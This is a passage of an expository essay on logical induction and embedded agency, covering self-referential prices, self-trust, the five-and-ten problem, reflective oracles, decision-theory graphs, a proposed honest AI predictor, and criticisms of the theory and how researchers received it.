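A hard-core bit has the same value whatever anyone believes about it. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about must also predict facts that depend on its own credences and choices, and its predictions can change those facts. MIRI compares this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

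### Bounded or embedded

Limited computing power is enough to make an agent logically uncertain. A chess program's estimate of the probability that White is winning may rise from 0.6 to 0.8 during ten seconds of search, although nobody has moved and the position does not depend on the program's estimate. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, I. J. Good called such time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977.

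Embedding adds a problem that computing power does not solve. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code and the exact state of the universe. If each could predict the other, both would always win, which is impossible. Simulation doesn't help, because each program would simulate the other simulating it, without end.

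### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor must assign prices to sentences about its own prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8", which can be expressed in arithmetic by a standard construction. A finite calculation determines whether χₙ is true, so a coherent reasoner would have to price it at 0 or 1. But either price would be wrong, because a price of 1 makes the sentence false and a price of 0 makes it true.

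The price that a logical inductor gives χₙ on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows:

1. Suppose the price kept falling below 0.75. The sentence would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, gain at least 0.25 and start again.
2. Suppose it kept rising above 0.85. The sentence would be false on those days, and a trader who sold a share each time would gain at least 0.85.
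3. The same argument works for any other margin around 0.8. Either pattern would give some efficient trader unlimited profits at limited risk, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

The price has to fall slightly below 0.8 on some days and not on others, so that the running proportion of true sentences keeps returning close to 80%. If the price were exactly 0.8 every day, every χₙ would be false, and a trader could earn 0.8 on each share it sold. Traders cannot profit by checking which side of 0.8 the price is on, because the number of shares they buy must vary continuously with the price. After day n, anyone with enough time can calculate what the price was, and the price of χₙ then moves to 0 or 1.

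In ordinary cases, logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own current prices. Suppose a fast program lists claims such as "today's price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.7". For large n, the price of such a claim on day n is close to 1 if the claim is clearly true and close to 0 if it is clearly false. The guarantee does not cover prices within a small margin of a boundary, such as 0.6 or 0.7 here. The margin shrinks as n grows, but the price of χₙ always stays inside it.

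### Trust in later prices

A Bayesian who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, because today's credence equals the average of tomorrow's possible credences. Logical inductors do not learn by conditioning, but they acquire a similar property:

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big]$$

Here f(n) is a later day, and 𝔼ₙ is an expected value computed from today's prices for statements about the later price. Suppose φ costs 0.6 today, but its expected later price is 0.9. A trader can buy φ for 0.6 and sell a bundle of shares that pays φ's later price for 0.9. On the later day, the trader sells φ for exactly what they owe on the bundle and keeps the 0.3 difference. A logical inductor's prices cannot allow this trade indefinitely.

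The self-trust theorem is roughly that a logical inductor's current credence in φ, given that its later price for φ will be above p, is at least p. For example, suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.25 to "the later price of φ will exceed 0.95". The price of "φ is true and its later price will exceed 0.95" must then be at least 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24. If it were only 0.20, a trader could buy one share of this joint claim, sell 0.95 of a share in the claim about the later price, and make nearly 0.04 up front. If the later price did exceed 0.95, the trader could sell the joint share for more than the 0.95 owed on the other claim. If it did not, both claims would be worthless.

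This version is slightly too strong, as a self-referential sentence shows. Let φ be the sentence "φ's later price will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so today's credence in φ given such a price should be 0. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. A logical inductor can then trust its later prices in general while expecting them to be wrong about paradoxical sentences.

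MIRI warns that agents who do not update by Bayes' theorem tend to work against their future selves. Self-trust removes one cause of this conflict, but it holds only for large n and concerns credences rather than choices.

### The five-and-ten problem

Choices are harder because an agent has to consider actions it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its universe, a short program that pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

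Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose an agent searches for a proof of S, then takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 if it doesn't. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, though one would expect it to find no proof and take the 10.

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. "I take the 10" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, including "I get 0". So S is true.
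3. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove the first two steps. They therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, axioms that prove this about a statement also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

The proof of S is valid, but S is true only because the agent takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call such proofs "spurious". An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and acts on the first one that establishes both payoffs, would take the 10 here. But if the universe were replaced with a more complicated program that had the same outputs, the spurious proof could be shorter.

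Agents that reason with probabilities have the same problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 gives "I take the 10" a probability of 0, so its expected payoff conditional on taking the 10 is 0 divided by 0. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code always has this problem. Demski and Garrabrant stress that giving up omniscience is not enough. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 that it will take the 10, and 0.0009 that it will take the 10 and get nothing. Conditional on taking the 10, it then expects to get nothing with 90% probability. As long as it keeps taking the 5, it never sees what the 10 pays, so nothing corrects this estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's credences fails for related reasons.

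One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take an act it did not expect to take. The agent then learns that taking the 10 yields 10, but it can draw wrong conclusions about acts that others predict. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare, random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing, but an agent would not learn this from random thefts.

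### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive agents defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, which avoids the question of what reward another option would have brought. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects only if tests provide evidence against that hypothesis. The same rule applies to its bets on digits of π.

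In their test case, the agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 1/2 and a second option with a reward of 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that maximises its reward cannot exist here. If it knew that it would take the safe option, the second option would be worth 1 and it would switch, but if it knew that it would switch, the second option would be worth 0. The bounded inductive agent learns to take the safe option on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent must eventually expect at least 1/2. The agent also cannot overestimate its rewards in the long run, so it cannot keep taking the second option often, because that option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

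The same reasoning solves a repeated five-and-ten problem in which $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of 1 passes every test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The belief that the $10 pays nothing cannot persist by keeping the agent from taking it, because the agent may not leave a higher promise untested just because its own forecast is low.

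Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis can bid up to its wealth or the reward it promises, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Hypotheses also get an allowance each round, for instance 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it eventually has enough to bid for another test. The computation takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses.

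The agent can take a very long time to choose the 10. Suppose the first hypothesis always recommends the 5 and bids 1/2, and only the tenth recommends the 10. With that allowance, the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save up a winning bid. The agent must also go on testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. This is harmless with banknotes, but it would be a bad rule if a test could destroy the agent.

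### Self-reference without computing limits

Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem of mutual prediction while leaving computing power unlimited. Their tool is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device O that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult O. Given a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, it satisfies

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\Rightarrow O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\Rightarrow O(M,p)=0$$

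If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle is consistent only if it answers "yes" 20% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.8. A logical inductor also arrives at 0.8 for χₙ, but there the number reflects uncertainty about a fact that ordinary calculation determines, whereas the program's output is random.

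Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist. An agent with two options can find the better one by asking a reflective oracle a single question, even if its environment contains other agents doing the same. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and in Matching Pennies each plays heads half the time. The theory treats the other agents as programs in the environment, so it doesn't require a special category of "player".

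These agents are still logically omniscient because, as MIRI notes, they need unlimited processing power. A chess program has limited computing power but no self-reference, so solving the problem of self-reference need not solve the problem of limited computing power, or vice versa. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings reflective oracles somewhat closer to practice by showing that a program can approximate some of them in the limit. It also acknowledges that the assumption that all players share the same oracle is hard to justify.

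*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) uses these oracles in a theory of agents that predict themselves. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, whereas a Cartesian agent's hypotheses cover only its environment. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

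The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two copies of one agent take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated agents, so the prior makes similarity between agents likely. The agent's predictions are guaranteed to be good only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent, which is at least as complicated as its own list of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet it.

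The framework of Meulemans and colleagues addresses self-reference but not bounded computation. Its ideal agent knows the exact probability of the next observation in each universe, whereas a logically uncertain agent has not worked these probabilities out. The researchers suggest that the theory could still help explain current AI models, which also predict actions and observations together.

### Policies as variables

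Graphical models can represent some of this self-prediction. In an ordinary influence diagram, a decision has no probability distribution until someone solves the diagram, so a node for a prediction of the decision has nothing to depend on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives decisions a distribution, so its graphs are not strictly influence diagrams. It also gives each variable a "mechanism" node that sets the variable's probability table. For a decision D, the mechanism is the decision rule D̃, which specifies what the agent does after each possible observation.

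In a simpler version of Drescher's problem, the small transparent box holds $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the large one if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In the graph, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. Different theories of rational choice then correspond to different calculations on the same graph:

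| Theory | Expected utility it maximises | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D = d and the observation] | $11,000 |
| Causal | E[U given do(D = d) and the observation] | $11,000 |
| Functional | E[U given do(D̃ = rule)] | $990,010 |

The first two theories recommend taking both boxes once the agent sees the million, so the predictor usually leaves the large box empty. The third has the agent choose a rule without conditioning on what it sees.

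The rule variable also prevents a cycle in the graph, because a prediction of what the agent would do on seeing a full box depends only on the rule. If the prediction depended on the decision itself, and the agent saw whether the large box was full before deciding, the arrows would form a cycle. An agent could then falsify every prediction by taking one box only when the large box was empty.

These graphs still treat computations as finished. The modeller has to specify what the predictor does for every possible rule, and the search for the best rule happens outside the graph, as with an ordinary influence diagram. The graph can represent uncertainty about which rule a given source code produces, much as a latent node represented the two calculators' product. But it has no variable for a half-finished deliberation, so it does not determine how further thought should change that uncertainty.

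If there are two copies of an agent, changing one copy's rule may also change the other's, depending on whether the arrows represent physical or logical causes. Functional decision theory needs logical causes, which nobody yet knows how to discover. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule by evidential reasoning is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only correlations.

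### Queries about one's own probabilities

A system that publishes forecasts faces both problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that answers questions with probabilities but has no stake in what happens as a result. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior Pₙ over statements in natural language, mathematics and code, given a fixed dataset. The paper separates the forecast Q the system computes from the forecast Q̃ it publishes.

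The published forecast is a variable in the system's model of the world, and the system treats publication as an intervention. Publishing a number can change beliefs about the future but not about the past, and its effects never feed back into training. If publication affects the event, the number to publish should satisfy

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\,do(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.5q when the published forecast is q. The only consistent forecast is 0.2. Other cases have several consistent forecasts, and an explicit, auditable procedure outside the predictor chooses among them. In some cases, no forecast is consistent. If depositors start a run exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, just as the price of a paradoxical sentence can be far from its truth value on any given day. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing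 a forecast that is as close as possible to the probability that results from publishing it. The system can also decline to answer.

The prior and the dataset already determine whether a statement such as "Pₙ(y | x) is below 0.4" is true, so the system's uncertainty about it is purely computational. This is a clear case of logical uncertainty about one's own ideal beliefs. If the system's forecasts are within 0.05 of the posterior Pₙ(y | x), a forecast of 0.3 is enough to conclude that the posterior is between 0.2 and 0.4. Such uncertainty matters in practice because a safety check has to decide whether the probability of harm is below a threshold.

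But the training target does not provide a credence for such a statement before the calculation is complete. A coherent posterior gives it a probability of 0 or 1, so any number in between is an approximation error that more computation should remove. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work. Until someone can bound the error, the system cannot determine how wide a margin its safety check needs.

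## Whether the limits of graphical models made logical induction necessary

The view that logical induction answers a failure of Bayesian networks, POMDPs and influence diagrams combines three claims: that the limits of graphical models led Garrabrant and colleagues to develop the theory, that no existing formalism could have done the same job, and that people who reason about unfinished computations need it.

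### What the theory set out to repair

The immediate predecessors of logical induction tried to assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic and had little to do with graphical models. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a 2012 proposal by Demski for an algorithm whose credences converge to coherent ones. At stage n, the algorithm is certain of every theorem with a proof of length n or less. They object that it could give a theorem any probability before it found the proof, which is when a credence is most useful. *Logical Induction* makes a similar objection to a 2014 report by Paul Christiano, who had weakened coherence in much the same way as Hacking.

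*Inductive Coherence* closed part of this gap in April 2016. Its algorithm, a variant of Demski's, generates random programs by tossing coins and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. It keeps a list if it can find no contradiction with the axioms and the lists it has already kept. A sentence's credence is the probability that the algorithm keeps a list containing it. If a program k bits long prints only one sentence, and the axioms do not refute that sentence, the sentence's limiting credence is at least 2^(−k), because the algorithm generates that program first with probability 2^(−k).

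The credences respect many logical relations before the proofs are found. But Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that they had no reason to expect a credence of 1/10 in the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. A companion paper described credences that do learn such frequencies, but the researchers did not yet know how to combine the two approaches. That September, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced logical induction, a "computable (though inefficient)" algorithm whose credences respect logical relations and learn frequencies.

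*Inductive Coherence* mentions graphical models only in passing, when it refers to Markov logic networks. *Logical Induction* names Bayesian networks once, to explain that belief propagation is the wrong algorithm to compare with a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also argue there that using a Markov logic network to reason about a program would require a node for every intermediate state of the program on every input. For a program that takes a 20-bit input and runs for 1,000 steps, the network would need about a billion nodes, whereas running the program once takes 1,000 steps. This is a good objection to a network that reproduces the whole computation. But a modeller can leave out the intermediate states and include only claims about outputs, as Yudkowsky did with the product of 678 and 987. The difficulty then is that the modeller has to supply the credences.

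Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction because no program can compute coherent credences for all of arithmetic. By 2026, at least one introduction to logical induction contrasted it with Bayesian networks on the grounds that updating a whole network is NP-hard, which is misleading as an account of its origins. A network with 30 binary variables requires a sum of at most about a billion terms, which a laptop can handle. Logical inductors cannot run in polynomial time, so they would be a poor remedy for slow inference.

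MIRI's researchers did care about one shortcoming of causal graphs. An agent comparing its options has to consider what would happen if its program returned an output that it won't return. Yudkowsky's decision theory needs arrows between mathematical facts to answer this, and nobody knows how to find them. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued in 2015 that such questions are central to designing robust decision-making algorithms. *Logical Induction* cites their argument in a list of open problems, because no theorem guarantees that a logical inductor gives sensible answers to these questions.

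### Whether an older formalism would have served

Most of the 17 desirable properties listed in *Logical Induction* come from earlier writers. A logical inductor has the first 12, including computability, coherence in the limit, self-knowledge and resistance to exploitation by efficient bettors.

None of the earlier formalisms that Garrabrant and colleagues discuss appears to have all twelve:

| Earlier approach | What it lacks |
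|---|---|
| Solomonoff's method | A program that computes it |
| Hutter and colleagues' prior over sentences | A program that approximates it |
| Demski's 2012 algorithm | Sensible credences before a proof arrives |
| *Inductive Coherence* | A guarantee that credences match observed frequencies |
| Markov logic networks | Credences in every sentence |
| Probabilistic numerics | Credences in every sentence |

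However, the choice of properties favours a new theory. Several of them make sense only for a reasoner that assigns a credence to every sentence of a rich language. A probabilistic method for integrals assigns no credence to the axioms of set theory or to statements about its own credences, because its designers never meant it to. The older methods do better on later properties. A logical inductor lacks both property 14, efficiency, and property 15, the ability to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision without wasting resources. Research on metareasoning is largely about property 15.

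Many entries on the list are decades older than logical induction, so the list was not designed to favor it. Good discussed computability in 1950, Hintikka proposed in 1962 that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it, and Savage asked in 1967 for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also question one of their own algorithm's properties, because it is "not completely clear" that this kind of self-knowledge is desirable. The shorter 2017 version of the paper is less balanced, because it lists only the first twelve properties, all of which logical inductors satisfy. Even the full count treats all the properties as equally important, whereas someone who has to decide tomorrow whether to trust a program would put efficiency and relevance to the decision first.

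Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their criterion for logical induction implies the other properties among the twelve, but they did not prove the converse, so those properties have not been shown to require logical induction. Only the requirement that efficient bettors cannot exploit the reasoner makes the criterion necessary, because the criterion is their formal version of that requirement.

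Other versions of the logical induction criterion are possible, and the published one can be oddly strict. Suppose a fast program lists one theorem a day, the market prices the nth theorem at 1 − 1/n on day n, and the proof arrives a day later. A trader who buys one share of each day's theorem gains 1/n each time, or about 14 in total over the first million days. This total grows without limit, so the market fails the criterion even though its prices approach 1 as they should. A market that loses a trillion to every trader and then stops losing would pass, because its losses are bounded.

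Garrabrant and colleagues call their theory "only one of many possible approaches" and name metareasoning and probabilistic numerics among the others. They also acknowledge that, unlike probabilistic methods for integration, it gives no immediate practical tool.

### A theory that nobody runs

People who need credences about mathematics often already have good ways to get them. Number theorists, for example, use heuristics due to Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra to predict class numbers, which measure how far a number system is from having unique factorisation into primes. For the systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the heuristics imply that 3 divides the class number in about 44% of cases. Making this prediction doesn't require a market in every sentence of arithmetic. A company that calibrates its error bars on thousands of similar equations doesn't need such a market either.

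Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this case in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. They say that a Bayesian prior on mathematics, updated on proofs, does not capture mathematical intuition well "unless we restrict the domain and craft a sensible prior". That exception covers most problems in probabilistic numerics and metareasoning.

Garrabrant and colleagues also defend theories that nobody can run. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's model is computationally intractable, and the theorist replying that the aim is to understand a phenomenon that will also matter for models people can run. They hope that engineers will be able to relate fast approximations to an ideal algorithm with known properties, as researchers have related one method of training neural networks to Bayesian inference. They also suggest that economists and game theorists could replace the logically omniscient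 reasoners in their models with logical inductors.

A good answer to the complaint about speed is that logical induction settled a question of principle. It showed that a program can learn about all of arithmetic without its credences fluctuating forever. It also needs very little information to learn from. If a theorem prover for Peano arithmetic supplies the theorems, the algorithm receives only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", where the numbers stand for basic sentences.

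But Demski and Garrabrant warn that whatever makes a model intractable can also make it too different from the phenomenon it is meant to explain. They raise this objection against AIXI, and it also applies to logical induction. A logical inductor finds patterns by going through every efficient trader in turn, and a mathematician who thinks of a promising approach to a conjecture is not obviously doing a faster version of the same thing.

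### nostalgebraist's objections

The blogger nostalgebraist made a more technical criticism in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. The criterion rules out unlimited profits but does not limit how long the market takes to correct a mistake. Therefore, even if we know that an algorithm is a logical inductor, we cannot infer anything about how good its credences are on any given day.

nostalgebraist compared this to finding the root of an equation. Newton's method converges to the root, but so, in a sense, does trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. To find the square root of 2 starting from 1, Newton's method takes three steps to get within about two millionths. The other search might try a billion fractions above 100 first.

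In an even more damaging example, nostalgebraist imagines changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders after some unimaginably large number. The changed algorithm loses the guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit it, but nobody will live long enough to see its prices differ from the original's. So if the prices people could see are any good, the guarantee is not the reason.

Kosoy answered several of these points in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. Kosoy argued that results about the limit are normal in theoretical computer science, and that they can show a goal is achievable before anyone knows how to achieve it efficiently. The shortened algorithm would also keep its guarantees against the traders it includes. Kosoy added that the order of the traders doesn't have to be arbitrary, since one can start with the shortest programs because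 simple patterns are more likely to be useful. nostalgebraist replied that results about a particular good order would be the real test of whether such methods could work in practice.

Another participant explained why no guarantee can protect the market against every trader from a fixed day onwards. Three digits far along in π have 1,000 possible values. A market that cannot yet distinguish these values prices each at about 1/1,000, so a trader with the right digits built in can multiply its money by 1,000. With ten digits, the factor is ten billion. The logical induction algorithm instead limits the total that each trader ever wins.

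Kosoy conceded that the criterion is too weak by itself, but pointed out that the algorithm has a stronger property, which roughly limits how many mistakes the market makes. The algorithm therefore guarantees more than the criterion requires, because simple traders near the start of the list can win only modest amounts. But nostalgebraist's main objection to the criterion still stands, because a limit on total losses doesn't determine how long the market takes to converge. Anyone who needs a credence today has to hope that the useful traders come early and that the market has already made the mistakes they can exploit.

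The participant who explained these limits used logical induction in research but thought practical algorithms were unlikely to look much like it, partly because prices at which the traders' demands balance are hard to find.

### How other researchers received it

The paper attracted attention outside MIRI soon after it appeared. Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, called it a "major 130-page paper" and said it directly addressed a question that readers of his blog had often raised. The 2017 version appeared at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Its new title uses the term "logical non-omniscience", which is closer to the one philosophers use, and Garrabrant and colleagues compare their approach with work in epistemic logic on how non-omniscient agents revise their beliefs.

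Some later technical work came from collaborations between MIRI and universities. Demski, for example, developed the theory of bounded inductive agents with the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In 2025, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* connected logical induction with older research on markets that learn to act.

Philosophers working on the same problem do not always mention logical induction. In June 2026, Mercier and colleagues ended their paper on computable inductive logic by saying that they were "still unsure how to define a computable probability function" that learns logically. *Logical Induction* had addressed exactly this question almost ten years earlier. They cite Hacking, Garber and Pettigrew on logical omniscience, but not logical induction, which is an obvious candidate. They might have rejected it anyway, since they see little use in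 probabilities that are computable only in the limit, and one bibliography is weak evidence about a whole discipline.
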